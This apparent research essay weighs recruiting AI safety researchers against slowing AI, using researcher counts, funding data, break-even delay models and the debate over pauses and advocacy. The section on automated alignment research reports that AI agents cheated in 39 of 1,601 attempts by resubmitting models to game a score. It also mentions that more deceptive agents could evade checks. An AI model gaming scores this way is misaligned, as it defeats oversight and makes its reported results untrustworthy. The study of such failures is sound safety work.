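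Cotton-Barratt came closest to comparing interventions. An abstract published by the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on risks from AI, describes a Global Priorities Project plan to model the cost-effectiveness of extra resources in AI safety, including diminishing returns. The model would compare direct safety work, which is better if human-level AI arrives soon, with theoretical work and building the field, which have later benefits. In an interview, *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, Cotton-Barratt again compared only kinds of safety research.

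Karnofsky discussed slowing AI as a harm. He thought that regulation at the time would probably be unhelpful or counterproductive. For instance, it might slow AI systems that posed few risks and did a lot of good, or drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that people funded to study the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract attention, which would make premature regulation more likely. These concerns are a reason to give slowing AI a low or negative score in 2016. He did not estimate how large the harm would be, or whether it would still outweigh the benefit once AI systems became more dangerous.

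If slowing AI had been scored separately in 2017, it would have had the same scale score as research, since both aim to prevent the same catastrophe. Its neglectedness score would have depended on existing spending, which 80,000 Hours assumes is at least $1 million a year for any problem it hasn't searched thoroughly. At $1 million, slowing AI gets 10 points for neglectedness, two more than AI risk as a whole. If Wiblin's 4 points for solvability are right for research, slowing AI would have outscored research only if doubling the $1 million effort removed more than about 0.1 percent of the risk. The break-even delay for an extra $1 million would have been about a tenth of the time remaining before AGI, or 3.3 years for someone who expected AGI in 2050.

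Splitting the problem in this way can distort the scores. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more pressing by redefining it. Slowing AI would have gained its two points just because someone counted it separately. The only protection is to estimate its solvability equally carefully, but in 2017 that estimate would have been almost pure guesswork.

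The thousands of capabilities researchers do not count towards either neglectedness score, because they are not trying to reduce the risk. Safety research is neglected in the formula because few people do it. The large number of capabilities researchers instead belongs under the solvability of slowing AI, as a reason to expect little delay from a given effort. The early argument compared the two head counts as if they measured the same thing.

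## How the safety field grew and what counts as safety work

In 2014, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute still did almost all AI safety work. They spent $1.75 million between them that year, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017). Spending nearly doubled to $3.28 million in 2015 and doubled again to $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had safety programmes.

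Farquhar counted only work that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. He left out computer scientists who studied software verification or auditing for other reasons, although some of their results might prove useful.

Spending probably grew faster than research. Several important researchers moved from the two institutes to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which are trying to build AGI. Farquhar assumed that each industry researcher cost $300,000 a year, so a poorly paid researcher who moved to OpenAI became about ten times as expensive in his figures without necessarily producing more.

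### Four hundred people

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) put the number of technical safety researchers at about 300, with another 100 people doing non-technical work such as policy research. McAleese counted full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half time count as one. He listed the organisations he knew of and estimated how many researchers each had from its website and publications, or by asking people who worked there.

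The technical estimates add up to 277 people, with a range of 99 to 558. McAleese got the range by adding up all the low estimates and all the high ones, which makes it too wide unless he was wrong in the same direction about nearly every organisation. The largest entry was for 80 people outside the listed organisations. He found them by checking authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, one by one, after Thomas Kwa pointed out that an earlier version counted many of them twice.

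One reader thought the non-technical figure should be about 55, because some of the listed institutes had only a few people working on AI safety. McAleese removed two organisations that had no full-time researchers and reduced several other entries, which left 86.

Other estimates from 2022 ranged from 100 to 300. The lowest came from Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, who counted about ten groups of ten researchers and said the total had been about 30 in 2017. The 2017 figure is consistent with Farquhar's budgets. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million, or $250,000 per fellow. At that rate, the whole field's 2016 spending would have paid for 26 researchers.

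Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), written for 80,000 Hours' profile of AI risk, estimated about 400 full-time equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 200 to 1,000. He combined three estimates using their geometric mean, which gives a single high value less weight than an ordinary average does. The last row follows from his figures.

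| Basis of the estimate | Technical research | Strategy and governance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organisations | 196 | 151 |
| Gavin Leech's method, which includes academics | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's list, slightly rearranged | 267 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

Hilton left out people still training for the field and people whose work might reduce the risk only indirectly, for example by improving how institutions make decisions. He estimated that about 800 more people worked in supporting roles, but the interval was 2 to 2,357.

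80,000 Hours had previously estimated 300 people. Hilton explained that the new figure of 400 reflected a better estimate rather than growth, and that the difference hardly mattered for decisions because the field was still tiny. That is reasonable for someone choosing between AI and malaria, but the difference matters more when comparing an extra safety researcher with a delay to AI, because the delay worth as much as one researcher is a quarter shorter if the field has 400 people instead of 300.

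### The 2025 count

McAleese counted again in 2025 and estimated that there were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. He searched for organisations on the web and with an AI research tool, then estimated their safety staff from their websites. His technical list had 70 entries, with estimates of 40 people at Anthropic (another leading AI company), 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

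Readers found both overcounts and undercounts. One organisation appeared on the technical list twice, with 10 people and then with 40. A researcher at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people said that perhaps a quarter of the institute's work was relevant. But a researcher at a Berkeley centre listed with 10 people said the centre had about 18. He added that many Chinese groups were missing and that the method overlooked people who do safety research at organisations with no safety label.

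Another reader noticed that McAleese had raised his figures for past years, and inferred that the 2025 count might be 50 to 100 percent too low. That would mean 900 to 1,200 people were doing technical safety research.

McAleese's method also understates past growth. He assumed that each organisation had always been its current size, so his figures include 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. He agreed with a reader that his total of about 50 for 2015 was too high. His estimate of 21 percent annual growth in technical staff is therefore probably too low. Growth from 300 to 600 in three years is 26 percent a year, although some of that increase comes from a more complete list.

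There is no comparable count for 2026. In *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, Qureshi (2025) explained that 80,000 Hours had replaced the article containing Hilton's number. A spring 2026 review of AI safety hiring still cited the 2023 figure and included a call for a new one. It projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships during 2026. If a quarter of them found full-time research jobs, the technical field would nearly double in a year. That may not happen, because the field has too few senior researchers to supervise them.

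### Academics who were working on something else

Leech's method gives a much higher number because it includes academics who do not consider themselves safety researchers. Many of them try to make AI systems robust, meaning harder to break with noise or attacks, or transparent, meaning people can see how the systems reach their answers. Companies want both qualities in ordinary products, and both could also help make AGI safe. Leech noted that transparency was central to six of eleven recent proposals for AGI safety.

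He started with a range of 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI. Let C be the share of their work that advances capabilities and S the share that makes present systems safer. Let p be the fraction of capabilities work that also makes present systems safer, and q the fraction of work on present safety that will help with AGI safety. The share that counts as AGI safety research is then Cpq + Sq.

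If C is 90 percent, S is 2 percent, p is 5 percent and q is 10 percent, the relevant share is 0.65 percent, or 585 of 90,000 academics. Leech deliberately assumed that their work was 80 percent less useful than work aimed at AGI, which leaves the equivalent of 117 dedicated researchers. The four percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on q, falling to zero if nothing learned from present systems carries over to AGI.

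Leech concluded that academics contributed at least as much, to within an order of magnitude, as the safety researchers in and around effective altruism. Several people who replied thought he had overestimated the academics' contribution. One expected research by people with other aims to help little with the core problems, and guessed that the dedicated researchers did about 70 percent of the valuable work. If the same split held in 2025, the 600 technical researchers and everyone else would together have done as much valuable work as about 860 dedicated researchers.

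Another reply gave the example of formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Nobody can yet write a specification for "doesn't manipulate us", so the method cannot show that an AI has this property. Someone else remarked that thousands of academics study animals, but nobody concludes from this that animal welfare is a crowded cause.

A reader who helped hospitals use AI in radiology thought Leech had left out too much. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models reliable, so the reader thought much of safety organisations' work on current models was not neglected at all. The reader also thought that more than 90 percent of research on explaining AI decisions did little to show how the models work. Leech later concluded that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound.

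The overlap can also make safety research less valuable. Suppose a company rewards a cleaning robot for removing dust, and the robot throws away dusty valuables or tears open a cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody will buy the robot until researchers find a better way to give it goals. A recruit who works on that problem adds one person to both safety research and capabilities research.

Counting academics shortens the break-even delay but makes little difference to the result of 80,000 Hours' formula. The problem is less neglected if they are included, but excluding them makes it less solvable instead, because some progress will happen without extra direct effort.

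### Staff and money on both sides

Estimates of the number of capabilities researchers vary even more. One informal estimate for 2018 was around 10,000, based on attendance at the main machine learning conferences and staff numbers at Google and DeepMind. In 2022, Todd put the number at over 100,000. McAleese thought it was far lower, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art.

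OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, though these totals include people who do no research. The number of machine learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, or grown by about 41 percent a year. A reader of the 2025 count inferred from figures like these that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, faster than safety research.

With 600 technical safety researchers, the estimates of 10,000 and 100,000 give ratios of about 17 and 167 to one. The ratio was at least 1,400 to one in 2012 if the 7,000 members of the IEEE society represent the capabilities field. The gap seems to have narrowed since then, but may have started to widen again.

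Donations to safety work have grown even faster than its staff. The main funders listed by Manifund, which makes grants for AI safety, gave about $570 million in 2025, and the forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion. The largest, Coefficient Giving, gave $409 million in 2025, and Manifund expects it to give $1 billion in 2026. These figures include a little double counting, because some funders give to others, and they leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

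FAR.AI, a research organisation that McAleese listed with 15 people, has secured funding commitments worth 17 times what the whole safety field spent in 2014 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

On 80,000 Hours' scale, AI safety scores about 4.5 points for neglectedness based on spending of $570 million a year, down from 8 points in 2017, when spending was $10 million. Based on its 1,100 people, it scores about 6. AI safety is therefore more neglected in people than in money, and a good researcher may be worth more to the field than their salary indicates.

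On the capabilities side, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than the year before. That is about 400 times the expected donations to AI safety.

But capital spending is a poor measure of capabilities research. Most of it buys data centres and chips, which the companies also use for search, advertising, cloud services and running existing AI models for customers. Amazon's share includes warehouses. The total leaves out researchers' salaries and all other companies, and some of the chips run safety experiments. If a twentieth of the total went to research that makes AI more capable, that would be about $36 billion, or 20 times the expected donations. The true share could easily be several times larger or smaller.

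### Six days

The break-even delay, as a share of the time left before AGI, is one divided by the number of safety researchers. It does not depend on the size of the capabilities field. With 600 technical safety researchers, the delay is 0.17 percent of the remaining time, or about six days if AGI is ten years away.

The table assumes ten years throughout, so the 2012 figure is shorter than the 9.6 years for someone who expected AGI in 2060.

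| Safety researchers | Number | Break-even delay | Recruits who add as much as a 10 percent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, full-time technical | 5 | 2 years | 0.5 |
| 2022, technical | 300 | 12 days | 30 |
| 2025, technical | 600 | 6 days | 60 |
| 2025, technical and non-technical | 1,100 | 3 days | 110 |

A one-year delay in 2012 added half as much safety work as one recruit. In 2025, it added the same amount as 60 recruits who each stay for ten years. The last row probably overstates the case for a delay, because the non-technical staff include advocates, some of whom campaign to slow AI and would not spend the extra time on research.

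If the work done each year grows only as the square root of the number of researchers, the break-even delay for 600 people is three days, and a 10 percent delay is worth 126 recruits. McAleese gave a reason to think output grows in proportion to the number of researchers. He used Lotka's law, a formula for how many people in a field publish each number of articles, and found that doubling the number of authors doubles the number of articles. But the formula guarantees that result, because doubling the total number of authors doubles the number at every level of output. McAleese also cautioned that more articles do not necessarily bring faster progress, and that extra researchers help more when they can split up the problems.

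Growth makes a delay even more valuable. At 21 percent a year, a field of 600 people grows to about 4,000 in ten years. One extra day at the end adds about 4,000 researcher-days, more than the 3,650 that someone recruited today contributes over the ten years. As in 2012, this holds only if people would join at the same rate even if AI progress slowed.

Doubts about whether slowing AI is beneficial lengthen the break-even delay, but not enough to restore the old result. If a delay has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing an equal amount of harm, the break-even delay rises from six days to a month.

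Removing capabilities researchers one at a time is still much less effective than recruiting safety researchers. If there are 100,000 capabilities researchers, one permanent departure delays AGI by about 53 minutes over ten years and is worth 1/167 of a safety recruit, or 1/17 if there are only 10,000. The old conclusion therefore still holds for someone deciding whether to persuade one person to leave capabilities research or another to join safety research, but not for anyone with a realistic chance of delaying the whole field by even a few weeks.

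### When AI does the research

These counts include only people, but AI systems have begun to do some safety research. AI models already help companies develop more capable successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether these models could help safety researchers as much.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known failures of AI models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks, in which users disguise a harmful request to get a model to comply. For each failure, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour and submitted the result for scoring. It could then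 see the other agents' results and try again.

Each method's score was the fraction of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one, averaged over three to five tests. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

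Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, excluding the chips used for training, compared with $1,200 for one person working for eight hours.

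The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly luck. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while six human proposals averaged 20 percent. But the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, and the people might have caught up if they had been able to revise.

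The agents also need people to identify a failure and build tests for it. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research whose quality is hard to judge. They also say they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They first called the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title describes the evidence better because it drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

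The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt. A more deceptive agent could be harder to catch, and checking its work would take up some of the human time it was supposed to save.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the gap. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72 percent. This test is closer to what safety researchers would need, because a weaker model was correcting a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve scores on the same kind of audit that produced these percentages, so its result might be worse on other tests.

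How agents change the break-even delay depends on how people use them. If agents make every safety researcher, including the new recruit, ten times as productive, a recruit and a delay both add ten times as much work, and the break-even delay is still six days. If agents instead work independently and do as much as 5,400 extra researchers, each day of delay adds 6,000 researcher-days. A human recruit still adds only 3,650 researcher-days in ten years, so a delay of about 15 hours adds as much work as one recruit.

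The second case assumes that agents can do every kind of safety research. If they can only improve scores on existing tests, all 600 people could leave that work to them and concentrate on problems that nobody yet knows how to measure. For those problems, the relevant head count is still the number of human researchers, so a recruit is again worth six days.

Capabilities researchers also use AI agents, and they usually find out sooner whether an idea works. Chen and colleagues expect the more serious failures to appear only after an AI has been working for days, which would make safety experiments slow, and they worry that capabilities may therefore improve faster than safety. If agents brought AGI forward from ten years away to five, a new safety researcher would have only five years to contribute, and a three-day delay would be worth as much as that researcher's work.

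## The same reasoning used for slowing AI

In 2012, safety research was the neglected option. By 2022, about 300 people were doing technical safety research, and some people who worried about AI thought slowing it had become the neglected option. Katja Grace made this case in a December 2022 essay for AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. In her experience, people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed or ignored active attempts to slow it down, though many tried not to speed it up.

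She could "go either way" on whether anyone should try to slow AI in the near term, but tentatively guessed yes. She mainly objected that people rejected a large set of options without much thought. These included a general slowdown, such as from a fall in funding, moving researchers to less dangerous work, and halting some kinds of work until people were confident the work was safe.

### Two standards of ambition

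Grace accused safety researchers of judging two hard problems by different standards. They worked enormously hard on the enormous difficulties of technical alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, but took the difficulty of coordinating to slow AI as a reason to give up. She wrote that there would be no AI safety community if Yudkowsky had treated the obstacles to alignment that way in 2005.

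Her charge weakens the premise that any achievable slowdown is tiny, because people who had hardly tried could not know what was achievable. But it does not show that a large slowdown is possible, and both problems might be hopeless.

Grace also suspected that people rounded small effects down to nothing. They dismiss a delay because it can't last forever, or a regulation because it misses one dangerous project. She thought huge efforts might delay AI by a couple of years, which would be very valuable. With 300 safety researchers and ten years to go, a two-year delay adds 600 researcher-years, as much as 60 recruits who each stay for ten years. Like the people who favoured recruiting, she accepted that more safety work lowers the risk. She also described benefits that a count of researcher-years leaves out. Relations between countries may improve during the extra time, and public opinion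 can change quickly, as it did in February 2020.

### Technologies people held back

Grace listed valuable technologies that people had slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed 500,000 people a year. Recombinant DNA researchers organised a moratorium on their own work, then agreed on guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

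Technologies can also stall when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace inferred that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

Her best example for AI is the genetic modification of humans. It could make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it, even without an explicit agreement not to. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

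The list is good evidence that restraint happens but poor evidence of how often it works, because Grace collected successes and did not count failed attempts to slow a technology. Few of her examples had as much money behind them as AI has in 2026.

The strep vaccine also illustrates the premise that slowing a technology does harm. Strep killed 500,000 people a year, or about 15 million in thirty years, though a vaccine would have saved only some of them. A later critic of an AI pause blamed the same agency for hundreds of thousands of deaths, because its approval process is so expensive that few new medicines get through. Another critic noted that some moratoriums end quickly, like the one on recombinant DNA in 1974, but that legislators turn others into indefinite bans. This critic feared that a campaign for an unspecified pause on AI would lead to an indefinite ban. Grace thought it far-fetched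 that AI research would never restart.

### Smaller ways to slow AI

Grace guessed that many people pictured terrorism or an implausible global agreement when they heard about slowing AI. She listed eleven methods that were more ordinary. People can decline to work on AI or fund it, and can persuade, pay or publicly criticise others to get them to stop too. Researchers who think their own work might kill everyone can organise. Laboratories can agree in advance on what would make them pause. Governments can restrict the production and sale of chips. Journals can record who made a discovery first without publishing the details, much as Leo Szilard and his colleagues did to keep nuclear research from Germany.

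These methods differ greatly in how much they could achieve. If 100,000 people work on capabilities, losing one of them for ten years would delay AGI by less than an hour. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would bring "a decent slow-down", though she admitted she had little evidence. Even a one-month delay would give 300 safety researchers another 25 researcher-years, as much as two and a half recruits would work in ten years.

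She also denied that coordination requires a treaty. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand without any agreement to do so, because nobody wants to eat it, and many social norms spread through stigma. Countries could adopt similar rules separately if each feared losing control to machines. This depends on how many people see the danger, and Grace was optimistic about that. The median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI would cause extinction at 5 to 10 percent, and she had rarely had trouble explaining the risk to strangers. One reader of her essay, however, reported that friends and family thought the idea was crazy.

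Grace addressed the premise that slowing AI may backfire. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, had predicted that attempts to slow AI through regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see safety researchers as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace replied that many AI researchers were worried too, so caution served their interests. She objected to calling such campaigns a betrayal, arguing that people have no right to endanger the world. She added that even if the safety community had to protect its friendships, others could campaign.

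None of this refutes Byrnes's prediction, but lost goodwill now matters less relative to the time a delay adds. A one-month delay would have added five researcher-months of safety work in 2012. With the 600 technical researchers of 2025, it adds 50 researcher-years. To cancel that out, a campaign would have to drive away five people who would each have worked on safety for ten years.

### When does it pay to race?

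People also worry that if careful developers slow down, careless ones will build AGI first. Grace examined this with a game in which two players each decide whether to build AI. A player gives up 1 unit to build. If only one player builds, that player takes the other's 10 units. But if either builds, there is a chance that both lose everything. She worked out the case in which that chance is 50 percent.

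Her game can be extended to any chance p of disaster. If the rival does not build, building yields 9(1 − p) − 11p, or 9 − 20p, and not building yields 0, so building is better only if p is below 45 percent. If the rival builds, building too yields −1 − 10p and not building yields −10, so building is better whenever p is below 90 percent.

Below 45 percent, each player therefore builds regardless of what the other does, and above 90 percent neither builds. Between these values, each does best by copying the other, so neither gains by breaking an agreement not to build, and the agreement can last.

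At the 5 to 10 percent risk that Grace quotes from surveys, these payoffs lead to a straightforward race. But the payoffs are invented, as she says, and they make extinction no worse than losing to the rival. If extinction costs 100 units instead of 10, the 45 percent threshold falls to about 8 percent. The 90 percent threshold stays the same because disaster in the game is equally likely whether one player builds or both do. The game therefore supports negotiation much better than it supports slowing down alone, since a country that dreads extinction much more than defeat would have reason to keep an agreement even at modest levels of risk, but would still build if its rival did.

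In a more detailed model, Grace gave one side a reckless rival and assumed that half of any safety work also helps the rival. With the numbers she chose, the careful side should put everything into safety, even though this guarantees that it loses the race. That is a good reason not to race, but also to fund safety research.

### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gave three reasons for not joining an effort to slow AI.

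Shah expected a slowdown to make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over later. A common worry is that a slowdown would build up a surplus of computing power, often called an overhang, and Shah added that better algorithms would build up too. Suppose a law freezes the largest training runs for four years, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years and better algorithms each year halve the computation needed. When the freeze ends, the same budget buys the equivalent of 4 × 16 = 64 times as much computation. Capabilities could then jump, and people would have less warning.

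Michael Dickens, a donor and researcher who writes about effective altruism, replied that a pause would also reduce demand for AI chips and so slow their development. He cited an AI Impacts study of similar cases in other industries, none of which matched the jump that people predict for AI. These are reasonable doubts about the size of the overhang, but they do not fully answer Shah, who was also concerned about algorithms. A rule about training runs would not stop people from improving algorithms on smaller models.

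Shah also thought that slowing AI would mostly penalise careful developers. If the public demands limits on computing power for "AGI companies", the limits may apply to companies that have AGI safety teams but not to those that dismiss talk of AGI and say they only build powerful tools. Grace had argued that even ignorant regulators can slow a broad field, because obstructing something takes less understanding than running it well. But that makes Shah's objection more pressing, because regulators need to understand AI well to make sure they slow the dangerous developers. Dickens, in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* (2025), acknowledged a similar worry, that American rules would help Chinese developers. He thought people could avoid this outcome and saw the worry as a reason to prefer global agreements, but did not argue the point in detail.

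Shah's remaining reason, which he presented as specific to him, was that he had limited resources and thought it better to use them on good alignment techniques than on trying to prevent AGI. Any argument from head counts leaves out this kind of consideration, because knowing that a group is small doesn't tell you whether a particular person would be good at its work.

However, some ways of slowing AI take little time away from research. One commenter on the forum post *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to Pause AI UK* pointed out that nobody can delegate actions such as voting or attending a protest. The comment suggests that people could do these things alongside their main work. An alignment researcher, for example, can spend an hour writing to a politician without giving up their career.

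Others who were open to a pause wanted it later. Safety researchers would then have more powerful models to study, and clearer evidence of danger might make a pause easier to win.

### More researchers than advocates

In 2024, after years of technical research, MIRI turned to campaigning for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI models.

At about the same time, Dickens changed his mind about policy work, which he had long thought was even less promising than technical research. In November 2024, he allocated $30,000 to PauseAI US, $5,000 to PauseAI Global and $5,000 to a small fund that tests messages about AI risk. He expected advocacy aimed at policymakers to do more good than public protest if both had similar funding, but he chose protest because it was so neglected.

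He supported the decision with a rough model in which policy work did about three times as much good per dollar as alignment research. The result depends heavily on how likely researchers are to solve alignment without government help. Research does more good if the chance is close to 50 percent, but with somewhat more pessimistic inputs, policy does over a thousand times as much good as research. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity, rejected the pessimism about research that many supporters of a pause share, arguing that people have often underestimated how fast scientific knowledge grows.

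In 2025, Dickens surveyed the field for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. In its summary of his report, Rethink Priorities estimated that putting safety ideas into practice, through advocacy, communication and drafting laws, received less than 10 percent as much funding as research. This figure is weak, because Dickens wrote that he had not seriously tried to estimate how much went to each.

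In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, made a more careful count of people using organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on American AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to one. He left out technical researchers and his own ten staff, who he expected would soon need other jobs.

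Counting his staff as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1, while adding the 64 people he mentions at three British research groups raises it to 4.8. He counted as advocates anyone who promoted active governance of any kind, so most of them were probably not trying to slow AI. The number of people in the United States working full time for a slowdown was therefore probably well below 56.

Green-Lowe argued that researchers help mainly by making advocates more effective, so each researcher is worth more when there are more advocates. He compared researchers to surveyors on a building site, where one surveyor is very useful to a thousand workers but a sixth surveyor is almost no help to a lone carpenter.

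Whether an extra advocate adds more than an extra researcher depends on how much weight research is given. Let r be the number of researchers and a the number of advocates, and suppose their joint effect is proportional to r^w × a^(1−w), where w is the weight of research. If w is 0.5, an extra advocate adds 3.6 times as much as an extra researcher. The existing ratio of researchers to advocates is best if w is 0.78. Green-Lowe thought the main task was to change companies' incentives and that people already knew enough about how to do it, which implies a low weight for research. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows which rules would help would choose a high weight. The head count doesn't show which weight is right. Green-Lowe also had an interest in the answer, because most of the field's large donors had refused to fund his group.

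He applied similar reasoning to laws. American developers faced almost no regulation in 2025, so he expected the first rules to bring the largest benefits at the lowest cost. He estimated that strict regulation would cost companies about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. He valued a life at $1 million, so a year of such rules would pay for itself by cutting the chance of a billion deaths by one in a million. Like Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar, this calculation makes almost any intervention that doesn't increase the danger look worthwhile.

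### PauseAI and its critics

PauseAI wants a global, indefinite pause on training frontier models, which cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but would allow safety research to continue. When Dickens reviewed PauseAI in 2024, PauseAI Global had no full-time employees and supported volunteers who organised protests. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, had a small staff that included one lobbyist.

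A critic quoted in the November 2024 forum thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* complained that "juvenile stunts" made safety advocates look less serious. The critic also thought a pause made sense only for people nearly certain of doom. A defender asked for evidence and replied that scale and neglectedness matter as well as tractability.

The critic overstated how much certainty a pause requires. Dickens put the chance of extinction at around 50 percent and still favoured a pause. He also thought AI was ten to a hundred times as dangerous as all other extinction risks combined. At those ratios, Beckstead's model supports a delay unless extra research does very little to reduce the risk from AI.

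A commenter on *Where I am donating in 2024*, the post in which Dickens explained his choices, made the more serious accusation that donations to PauseAI US did more harm than good, because the group could not avoid risky actions, "including deception". PauseAI Global had also made a claim that people who knew about cybersecurity would dismiss, though its leaders edited it after the commenter spoke to them. If the accusation against PauseAI US is right, its small budget is no reason to give it more money.

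### What a changed vote might cost

By late 2025, Dickens thought letters to Congress might be the most important thing PauseAI US organised. In *Writing Your Representatives*, he estimated that it takes about 17,000 messages to change the outcome of a vote in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in the US Congress. His median cost estimates were $440,000 and $58 million, or about $26 per message in both cases.

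The evidence comes mainly from two experiments described in *Writing Your Representatives*. In each, researchers randomly chose which state legislators would receive messages from volunteers in favour of a bill, then compared their votes with those of the other legislators. Both found a statistically significant effect. Dickens called none of the evidence strong. Members of Congress also receive far more attention than state legislators, so each message may matter less to them.

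To compare this with research, suppose a safety researcher costs $250,000 a year, as at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2016. Ten years of work cost $2.5 million, so $58 million pays for about 23 recruits. With 600 researchers and AGI ten years away, each recruit is worth a delay of about six days. The campaign therefore matches recruitment if the law it wins delays AGI by about 140 days.

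| Delay caused by the law | Recruits who add as much work | Cost of those recruits | Value per dollar compared with recruiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 | $12.5 million | about a fifth |
| 4.6 months | 23 | $58 million | equal |
| 1 year | 60 | $150 million | 2.6 times |

The length of the delay matters most, but Dickens's estimate covers only the vote. Many AI bills would not delay AGI at all. A bill can also pass the legislature and never become law, as when California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. If half of the bills that pass never take effect, one that does has to delay AGI by nine months to break even.

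The campaigns so far are much smaller than the model requires. ControlAI is an advocacy group that began in Britain and expanded to the United States in 2025. According to ControlAI's *Mail your Congress Members*, a web page that generates letters, more than 15,000 people have contacted their representatives. At one message each, that is 0.7 percent of the 2.2 million messages required, and at three each it is 2 percent.

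### Why funders held back

Muehlhauser, who had counted fewer than five safety researchers in 2012, later worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy. In 2021 he wrote that there was no consensus even on whether hastening AI was good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. Green-Lowe thought such caution was out of date by 2025.

Another employee of the foundation, also speaking personally, gave its critics a fuller explanation. The foundation had funded some advocacy, by the Institute for Progress and the policy writer Sam Hammond, because both had communicated well with policymakers. The employee wanted more advocacy to happen than the foundation should fund, because the foundation had a higher bar for grants and was not always the right funder. The employee thought that calling for a pause might start useful discussion of narrower rules, but might also put off the experts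 whom policymakers consult. The employee also said that some activists oversimplified their claims, and that bad arguments could win short-term victories that damaged the cause. The employee cared more about how well people did advocacy than about which kind was most neglected.

Dickens thought this approach favoured organisations that looked respectable and played down extinction. Open Philanthropy had given $105 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre whose work he considered mostly irrelevant to extinction. Green-Lowe's group wanted $1.6 million for 2025, so $105 million would have funded it for about 65 years at that rate. In a comment on Manifund, Dickens praised the group as one of the few with a concrete plan for reducing existential risk. The foundation's employee had also thought the group was doing good work, so its failure to raise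 money doesn't prove that everyone who knew it judged it unpromising.

The law also keeps some advocacy short of money for reasons unrelated to its quality. Political action committees depend on many small donors because the law caps how much each person may give, and money in a donor-advised fund cannot go to political groups. Large donations can also do harm in Washington. *Talking to Congress* reported that many insiders saw AI safety lobbying as a billionaire-backed attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. It recommended that ordinary constituents contact Congress. A field can therefore be short of volunteers and small donors even when another large grant would do it little good.

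These explanations make it less likely that advocacy is neglected only because it doesn't work, but having fewer people gives advocacy only a modest advantage. Assuming logarithmic returns, with 56 advocates and 600 technical researchers, an extra advocate does more good than an extra technical researcher if doubling advocacy would remove more than about 9 percent as much risk as doubling technical research. For the same comparison with the 202.5 governance researchers, the threshold is about 28 percent. Someone could easily believe that advocacy falls below either threshold.

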